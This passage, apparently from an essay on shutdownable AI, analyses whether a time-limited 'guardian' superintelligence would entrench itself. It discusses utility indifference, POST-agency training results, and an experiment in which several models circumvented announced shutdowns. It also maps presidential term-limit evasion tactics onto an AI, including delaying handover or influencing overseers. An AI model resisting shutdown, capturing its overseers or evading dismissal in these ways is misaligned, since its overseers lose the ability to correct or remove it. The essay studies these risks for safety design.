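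One idea from that work is *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. Suppose the guardian expects a utility of N if it stays on and S if it shuts down, and the chance of shutdown is p. Designers add N − S to its utility whenever it shuts down, so each plan is worth

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The chance of shutdown has dropped out, so the guardian gains nothing by changing it. But so has S, which covers everything that happens after the guardian has gone. The guardian therefore plans as though its term will never end, and has no reason to train crews to run the ports in year 11. It also wouldn't give up anything to repair a broken off switch, so it fails the third of Soares and colleagues' requirements.

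The guardian could also try to influence which futures the average N covers, which researchers call managing the news. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out well, worth 100, or badly, worth 0. If dismissal has nothing to do with how things turn out, N is 50. If the guardian can arrange for people to dismiss it whenever things go badly, and only then, it stays on only when they go well, and N rises to 100 even though the world is no better.

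### Agents without a preference about when they end

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts from two theorems, one of them Thornley's own, which show that ordinary agents are rarely indifferent about when they shut down. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, making the long one slightly better makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. Thornley calls this a "knife edge".

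The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that small improvements always break ties in this way. People's preferences are often incomplete. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers the mint with chips to the plain mint. He proposes training agents whose preferences have a gap like this wherever two lives differ in length. This condition is called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. The agent can want more paperclips or more elections, but it has preferences only between futures in which it shuts down at the same time. When the lengths differ, it chooses at random.

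Together with some other conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls neutrality. A neutral agent acts as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment, so it won't give anything up to lengthen or shorten its life. This improves on utility indifference because the agent plans for each possible length of life, not only the one in which it stays on. A neutral guardian will train the crews if its preferences cover what happens after it is gone.

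For the same reason, the guardian may also bind its successors. Among futures in which it leaves after exactly ten years, it prefers those where nobody can reverse its work, and neutrality doesn't change that. Someone who appears to be a co-author of *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) answered a similar question about agents that build other agents. The writer conceded that POST alone gives no guarantee, because an agent would build others if that looked good enough for every possible length of life, but added that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice. This is less reassuring for a guardian, which could bind its successors openly, through popular laws.

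Choosing at random also causes problems for expiry dates. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, an agent will shut down after two steps unless it presses a button that gives it a third. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time. Nobody who gives a guardian a ten-year term wants it to have an even chance of extending that term. Neutrality prevents only the extensions that require the agent to give something up, so designers would have to make sure that every way of extending the term requires a sacrifice.

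### Results and objections

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral by having them play 32 rounds that all looked the same. The more often an agent had chosen a length, the less reward it got for choosing it again. It couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose at random. In small grids with coins to collect, these agents became much more neutral. In grids they hadn't seen before, they also collected 11 to 18 percent more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents trained in the usual way, which surprised the researchers.

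They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between shorter and longer runs. After training, the probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5 to 48.7 percent for Qwen and from 78.9 to 50.2 percent for Llama.

In a harder test, the models could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. For example, a model might score 10 points in a short run and 100 in a long one, with each equally likely. It could raise the probability of the long run to 90 percent, but would then score only 9 or 95. This trade raises the expected score from 55 to 86.4, but a neutral agent refuses it because the score is lower at both lengths. Training reduced the average probability of accepting such trades from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama.

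These results are encouraging because the models had never seen this type of question in training, but they fall far short of what a guardian would need. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about scores, and even after training they gave the wrong answer a substantial probability. Training also made Llama too reluctant to delay shutdown, even when delaying was better at every length.

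Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. He compares it to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, that they will be richer either way if they don't pay, and that they should therefore not pay. The mistake is to treat the outcome as fixed when the choice affects it. In his example, half the time a neutral agent chooses to live for two steps instead of five, however many coins it gives up by doing so. This is a serious objection to making every AI system neutral, but a weaker one to giving a guardian an end date, because people who set the date have already decided that the guardian should go even if it could do more good by staying.

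Thorstad also challenges the theorem behind Thornley's work. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably stop people from pressing the off switch. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down gives the agent new reasons to do so. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request from worried humans is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an agent that respects them has a further reason to comply.

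Thorstad's point about evidence doesn't apply to a fixed expiry date. The people who chose the date ten years earlier knew nothing about how the guardian would perform, so reaching it gives the guardian no reason to think it has made a mistake, whereas a vote against renewal would. Designers who expect the guardian to learn from human judgement therefore have good reason to prefer renewal by vote to automatic expiry. Thorstad's other point, about respect for human wishes, applies to both arrangements.

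Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that comes fairly close to an expiry. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the instructions also told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Other researchers found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down.

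Newer models have replaced all of these. Thorstad considers the results weak evidence of a general tendency, partly because the models may just have been trying to finish their assigned task. That reading seems right, but it isn't very reassuring here, because a guardian with a maximizing mandate always has an unfinished task.

Designers could go further and give the guardian the goal of shutting itself down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design of this type, which shuts itself down immediately if it can. A guardian like that wouldn't stay past its ten-year mandate, but it would shut down before completing it.

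### Dictators, emergencies and presidents

Humans have long experience of giving people great power for a short time. In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed a dictator for at most six months. For centuries most dictators left on time, often early. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally, which earlier dictators generally did not, so although the six-month rule hadn't changed, nobody else was strong enough to enforce it.

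Modern emergency laws often include a sunset clause, which ends a power on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States Congress set sixteen sections of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A sunset clause makes legislators review a power, but by then an agency may depend on it, and few politicians want the blame for what happens after it lapses.

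In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making a state of emergency harder to renew over time. A simple majority of the legislature could approve it for a couple of months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70, and any later ones 80. If a guardian's mandate followed the same rule, any group with more than a fifth of the votes could eventually end it. This would be a good protection when people disagree about the guardian, but not when the guardian has convinced nearly everyone, or when they are all afraid to manage without it.

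*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) provides the most systematic evidence on whether leaders leave when their terms end. It covers 234 presidential terms due to expire between 2000 and 2018, in 106 countries. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. Two thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded.

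Each of these presidents found a method that was at least arguably legal, rather than simply ignoring the constitution. The table below gives the main method in each attempt and an equivalent for the guardian. The equivalents are not part of the study.

| Method | Attempts | Succeeded | What the guardian might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% | Persuade parliaments to move the date |
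| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% | Obtain a ruling that running ports isn't "authority" |
| Install a successor the president controls | 6 | 33% | Hand over to a system it built |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% | Return as a new version with a new ten-year term |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% | Report that a crisis makes handover unsafe |

Some of these numbers are very small, and presidents choose the method they expect to work, so the success rates don't show which loophole is the most dangerous. For example, the sixteen attempts to completely abolish term limits all succeeded, probably because only very powerful presidents tried. The list of methods is more useful, because a mandate that says only "ten years" doesn't rule out any of the five.

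Versteeg and colleagues also found that only one court, Colombia's constitutional court, stopped a president from overstaying. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president to stay. Widespread public resistance was the usual reason attempts failed. Trying to amend a constitution is highly visible, which gives opponents something to organize against. This is probably the best argument for a fixed expiry date, which can't make a guardian leave but lets everyone know when to start objecting.

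Public opinion can instead favor extending a mandate. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 percent of voters then approved the constitutional change in a referendum. That result would have met every threshold in Ackerman's scheme. Kagame waited until after the vote to announce that he would run, and presented his decision as a reluctant response to the people's request. A guardian that had kept everyone safe for ten years might well receive the same request without asking for it.

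Dixon and Landau (2020) suggest in *Constitutional End Games* that leaders comply more readily with limits that let them return to office later. A compulsory break also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. For a guardian, a two-year break after every five years in office would also show whether people can manage alone. But a guardian that expected and wanted to return would have a reason to make those two years go badly.

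Presidents differ from a guardian in several ways that limit the comparison. They are ambitious people who fought to get the job, so we can infer almost nothing from the fraction who try to keep it about a system whose designers choose its goals. They also die, which eventually ends even a successful evasion of term limits. And they depend on soldiers, officials and party members, any of whom may refuse to help. In Burkina Faso, an attempt to amend the term limit failed after crowds burned down the parliament building. A guardian that runs the transport and security systems itself needs far fewer people to cooperate, so the public resistance that stopped most of the failed attempts might not stop it.

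## Whether a bounded guardian still has reason to entrench itself

A guardian doesn't need a taste for power to hold on to its position. It only needs a promise to keep and good grounds for thinking that it keeps the promise better than its replacements would. The argument goes like this:

1. The guardian must meet its mandate with high confidence.
2. Threats to the mandate persist.
3. The guardian's position reduces those threats.
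4. Losing the position would raise the risk.
5. So the guardian should make its position secure.

None of these five steps requires a maximizing mandate. A guardian whose only duty is to keep three options at a modest level could accept them all.

*The Veto Variable* makes the sharpest version of this argument. It concerns an agent that regards its goal as settled, meaning that it sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake in the goal or in its own work. Humans who can override such an agent might revoke its goal at any moment. This lowers how much of almost any goal the agent can expect to achieve, so it gains if humans become less likely to use their veto. A goal that includes human welfare rules out removing the humans, but not managing them so that they never object. The running case has the same gap, because its floor covers attempts to switch the guardian off but not people's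 wish to try.

### How much risk a floor allows

Suppose an option has the same chance r of closing for good in each year. The chance that it is still open after T years is (1 − r)^T. If the guardian must keep it open for the whole period with confidence c, the largest yearly risk it can allow is

r = 1 − c^(1/T)

The table uses a confidence of 90 percent. In the last column, humans without a guardian face a risk of 1 percent a year.

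| Years covered | Largest constant yearly risk | Chance that humans alone keep the option open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05% | 90.4% |
| 30 | 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 0.105% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0105% | 0.004% |
| No end | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Under these assumptions, the ten-year mandate can be met without a guardian, but the hundred-year mandate requires one that removes about nine tenths of the risk.

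A floor with no end date can't allow any constant yearly risk, however small. The risk has to fall toward zero, and fast enough. If it is 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third and so on, the chance that the option is still open drops below 90 percent after about 21,000 years. If the risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a tenth every year, the option has a 90.5 percent chance of never closing.

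The guardian's own risk of failure weakens the claim that its position keeps the promise. Suppose the guardian cuts the yearly risk to 0.05 percent, all of it from the chance that the guardian itself breaks down or goes wrong. It comfortably meets the hundred-year floor, with a 95 percent chance of success. But after about 210 years the chance falls below 90 percent, so a guardian that stayed in power forever would still break a perpetual floor unless its failure rate kept falling. It might respond by improving itself without limit, which would be another way to gather power.

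### Losses that people can repair

The calculations so far assume that every loss is permanent and require confidence over the whole period. The running case requires only 95 percent confidence in each year. If nobody can reopen a closed option, this weaker requirement makes little difference, because with a 1 percent risk of closure each year, the chance that the option is still open falls below 95 percent in the sixth year.

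If people can reopen it, the difference is large. Let s be the chance, in any year when the option is closed, that people get it back. In the long run the option is open for a fraction

s/(r + s)

of the time. When r is 1 percent, an s of 19 percent is enough to reach 95 percent, which means that closures last a little over five years on average. A country that loses its elections about once a century and recovers them within about five years would therefore meet the yearly floor forever with no guardian.

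Five years of dictatorship is terrible, and designers might well refuse to accept it. Still, helping people recover takes much less power than preventing every loss. The guardian could keep spare ships, copies of electoral rolls, and courts that work without it, without having to watch every army. The argument that the guardian has reason to entrench itself is much stronger when the loss is irreversible, such as extinction or a ruler whom nobody can ever remove.

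### The bounds separately and together

Of the three bounds, only the floor lets the guardian do less than the most it can to preserve options, and only if the guardian settles for a plan that is good enough. Thorstad reports Dmitri Gallow's related point that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards maximising the chance that they remain.

The slack can be small, however. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.05 percent under the guardian and 1 percent without it. The guardian could then spend five years switched off and still meet the hundred-year floor, so inspections and short shutdowns are no problem. But if the yearly chance of permanent dismissal is above roughly 1 in 600, which is far lower than the rate at which voters replace governments, the guardian can no longer meet the 90 percent floor and has reason to make dismissal less likely.

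A horizon limit reduces the number of years the guardian considers. If humans alone have a 1 percent chance of losing the option each year, a guardian with a moving ten-year window always sees a 90.4 percent chance that they will keep it open for the next ten years, so it never needs its position. The limit removes the reason to entrench by excluding later years, even though humans alone have only a 37 percent chance of keeping the option open for a century.

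Discounting has a weaker effect under a maximizing mandate. In the example of the robot with the two buttons, if the human never uses the pause button, the highest chance of destruction that the robot will accept at each step is proportional to (1 − γ)/γ. Using Heitzig and Potham's objective with the same settings as before, the robot leaves its destroy button working if the chance of destruction at each step is below about 1 in 400,000 when γ is 0.99, 1 in 37,000 when γ is 0.9, and 1 in 4,000 when γ is 0.5. Making the robot more short-sighted by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 therefore raises the risk it will accept about a hundredfold, but that risk is still small.

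A short horizon may also make a powerful AI behave worse. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an extremely powerful AI with a long horizon has reason to restrain itself, and even to nurture humans, because it benefits from what they produce. It might even accept binding limits on its own power, as rulers have sometimes done to persuade their subjects to invest. A short horizon removes this restraint and may encourage the AI to take resources in especially harmful ways.

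Suppose a guardian earns one point a year by buying ships from private yards. If it seizes the yards instead, it earns 3 points this year and 0.2 in each later year, because the owners stop building. Over a three-year window, seizing earns 3.4 points and buying earns 3. Over ten years, seizing earns 4.8 and buying earns 10. This difference is a good reason not to make the window very short, but a longer window restrains the guardian only while it needs something from people. A guardian that could build all the ships itself would lose nothing by driving the owners out of business.

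An expiry date makes it certain that the guardian will lose its position. The resulting rise in risk matters to the guardian only if the years after expiry count. If they do, a guardian with a ten-year term knows from the start that the yearly risk will jump from 0.05 to 1 percent when it leaves, and it has ten years to do something about that.

The next table combines each time limit with a floor at 90 percent confidence, again with a human risk of 1 percent a year.

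| Mandate | Years that count | Does the floor require the guardian's position? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor alone | All | Yes, unless the risk to humans falls fast enough |
| Floor with a moving ten-year window | Always the next ten | No |
| Floor with a ten-year term, later years count | All | Yes, but the guardian must leave in year ten |
| Floor with a ten-year term, later years don't count | The first ten | No |

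Under the two mandates that give the guardian no reason to entrench itself, humans also have no reason to appoint it, because they can meet the floor alone over the years that count. But if the human risk is 3 percent a year, humans alone have only a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years, so the guardian is useful and again has a reason to keep its position. Even then, a strict combination of bounds leaves much more slack than a floor alone. Because later years don't count, the guardian could be switched off for three of its ten years and still meet the floor, compared with five years in a hundred in the earlier example.

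### Rivals that could close every option at once

The calculations assume that the guardian knows what risks it faces and that those risks stay roughly constant. A rival superintelligence could close all three options in a day, well within any useful horizon, and might leave nobody able to reopen them.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the best defence of a narrowly limited guardian, takes this threat very seriously. It proposes a superintelligence whose job is to keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as large-scale bioterrorism. The proposal is modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The essay assumes people have largely worked out how to make AI systems do what they intend. It argues that the major powers could all accept such a guardian because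 it would protect everyone during a dangerous period and leave larger questions, such as who gets what in space, to wiser people later.

The night watchman's job is narrow, but its position would be very strong. It would stop anyone from building a comparable AI that wasn't aligned to it, or audit such systems to make sure they were harmless. It would keep improving itself so that other AI systems could safely become more capable too. It would also prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed in advance. The proposal therefore accepts most of the entrenchment argument and relies on those procedures to keep the arrangement reversible.

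If a guardian has rivals, maintaining even a modest floor can become an open-ended task. Suppose twenty developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of building a system that could permanently close every option. Together they create a risk of about 0.2 percent a year, nearly twice what the hundred-year floor allows, so the guardian would have to inspect or stop some of them. It would also have to stay more powerful than any of them, and no fixed amount of computing power guarantees that.

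The best reply is to state a level of risk that the guardian must tolerate. For example, the mandate could forbid the guardian to take new powers to push the yearly risk below 0.2 percent, and let humans decide whether to grant more if the risk rises above that. This would prevent the guardian from using every remote danger as a reason to expand. The limit works less well against a rival that could act within hours, before any parliament could meet. The guardian would then need some emergency powers in advance, which would have to lapse automatically.

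The night-watchman essay also suggests dividing the guardian into separate systems, so that one decides what to do, another checks that the action is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. This would help if one system wrongly declared an emergency, but much less if all three had the same training and made the same mistake.

### Doubt about whether the floor holds

A guardian can meet its floor and still be unable to show that it has. At 95 percent confidence, ten years without a coup rule out only yearly risks above about 26 percent. The guardian would need about 2,800 years without a failure to show from the record alone that the yearly risk is below 0.105 percent. It therefore has to rely on forecasts, which it can nearly always improve a little by watching people more closely.

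Tarsney shows why agents with very different goals would seek information. If an agent sacrifices nothing to get information, having it never rules out anything the agent could otherwise have done, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. A guardian with no duty to protect privacy may sacrifice almost nothing by reading everyone's messages.

A panel of humans could judge compliance instead. The mandate would then require the guardian to satisfy the panel that the floor was holding, not to become certain of it for itself. The panel could accept ordinary evidence and refuse requests for more surveillance. The night-watchman essay proposes a similar body to settle unclear cases, but also suggests that the AI could simulate a panel of people and follow what they would agree on. The simulation would be quicker, but it would return the decision to the system that the panel was supposed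 to check.

A human panel gives the guardian a small group of people to influence. *The Veto Variable* calculates how strongly a goal of promoting everyone's welfare would discourage an agent from capturing its overseers. It assumes that welfare adds up across people, that only the captured overseers suffer, and that the agent sees no value in having its own mistakes corrected. Under these assumptions, the agent loses by capturing the overseers only if their share of the population is larger than the extra share of its goal that it would achieve. If 50,000 legislators hold the off switch for 8 billion people, they make up 1 in 160,000 of the population. The agent would then gain from capturing them if doing so achieved more than an extra 1/160,000 of its goal, even if it ruined all 50,000 lives. The exact threshold depends on treating total welfare and full achievement of the goal as the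 same quantity, which the paper assumes without evidence.

A floor measured across billions of people has the same weakness here as it did with the poor island that the guardian could neglect. Designers could fix this by listing the overseers' independence separately, with its own floor. The guardian would then breach its mandate if it manipulated a majority of the panel, however well everyone else was doing. Manipulation is hard to define, though, because a good guardian must also be able to tell its overseers that they are making a mistake.

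### Doubt about who takes over

A guardian may expect its successors to be incompetent, corrupt or hostile to one of the options it protects. This expectation is the most persistent source of pressure to entrench itself, because it can arise under any mandate that includes the years after the guardian leaves. Even a guardian with a perfect record and no rivals might be unwilling to hand elections over to a party that had promised to abolish them.

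The best reply is to build the protection into human institutions, and a guardian with a perpetual floor then does better to leave. Suppose the guardian trains crews, strengthens courts and spreads control over the ports, and that this work lowers the annual risk humans would face alone, which starts at 1 percent, by a twentieth of its current value each year. If the guardian leaves after 14 years, humans begin alone with an annual risk of just under half a percent, which keeps falling. The chance that the option never closes is then 90.1 percent, enough to meet the perpetual floor. If the guardian stays, a constant annual risk of 0.05 percent would break that floor after about 210 years.

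The result depends on the risk continuing to fall after the guardian leaves. If the risk stops falling when it leaves, the guardian has to stay for 39 years to meet even the hundred-year floor, and no stay is long enough to meet the perpetual one. Schools that train new crews and courts that can correct themselves therefore matter more than stocks of ships. People also need a way to check the guardian's estimate of how ready they are, since a low estimate gives it a reason to stay.

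The procedure for ending the mandate can also undermine a handover. The night-watchman essay would require a consensus of the world's major powers to amend the guardian's duties or retire it. If five powers each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, they would all agree only about a third of the time. A power that benefited from the guardian's rule could keep the guardian in place by refusing to agree.

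One commenter on the essay notes that the terms of an exit depend on what happens if negotiations fail. Today war is the last resort. If the guardian bans war, whatever replaces it determines who can hold out for better terms. A default that ends the guardian's authority is therefore safer than one that continues it, provided people can already maintain the floor themselves. If they can't, any country willing to risk disaster could use the deadline to extract concessions from the others.

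### When a reason becomes decisive

An agent can have a reason to entrench itself and still decide against it. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it can't predict what an agent will do. If the agent would lose more than it gains from every way of weakening the veto, it leaves the veto alone, even though it does worse than it would have without the veto. The paper describes the task of alignment as keeping the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade".

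Thorstad describes two ways an agent could come to accept human disempowerment. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm. In rapid swamping, it gives so much weight to some other goal that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the harm.

Swamping depends on the length of the mandate. Suppose the guardian gains one point for each year in which the floor holds and takes a single penalty of 20 points if it removes people's ability to dismiss it. If entrenchment makes the floor hold in an extra tenth of the years, it adds one point over ten years and 100 points over a thousand, before the penalty. If the guardian weights every year equally, the gain exceeds the penalty once the mandate is longer than 200 years. A short mandate therefore protects people even when the guardian cares too little about their right to dismiss it, while under a perpetual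 mandate the gain eventually exceeds any finite penalty unless the guardian discounts later years.

Giving dismissal the highest priority would avoid this. A milder option is an aversion to seizing power. Tarsney observes that if an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kind of action, nobody can be sure it will take that action, however useful. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to seizing power than an attraction to it. A guardian's designers would have to build in the aversion deliberately and check that it covered slow ways of seizing power, such as making people dependent, as well as sudden ones.

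A guardian that counts only its mandate has decisive reason to entrench itself if people can't meet the floor without it, no gentler plan would work, the attempt is likely enough to succeed, and the guardian sees no value in being corrected. The last condition, the guardian's confidence in itself, may be the hardest to control. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its argument reverses for an agent that is truly uncertain about its objective, as long as the uncertainty is well calibrated and humans use their veto sensibly.

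Suppose the guardian has a plan that is worth 3 points if it is good for people and −10 if it is bad, and the guardian thinks the plan is 80 percent likely to be good. Acting alone is worth 0.4 points on average. Letting humans veto the plan is worth 2.4 if they always judge it correctly, and is still better than acting alone if they are wrong less than 45 percent of the time. If the guardian is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, letting humans decide is better only if they are wrong less than about 3 percent of the time.

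A guardian that has made good decisions for thirty years would have some grounds for being that sure. Its overseers, who have had little practice in the meantime, would probably be wrong more than 3 percent of the time. The guardian's reason to override them could therefore become decisive even though nobody had changed the mandate. A fixed expiry date would help by removing the guardian before then.
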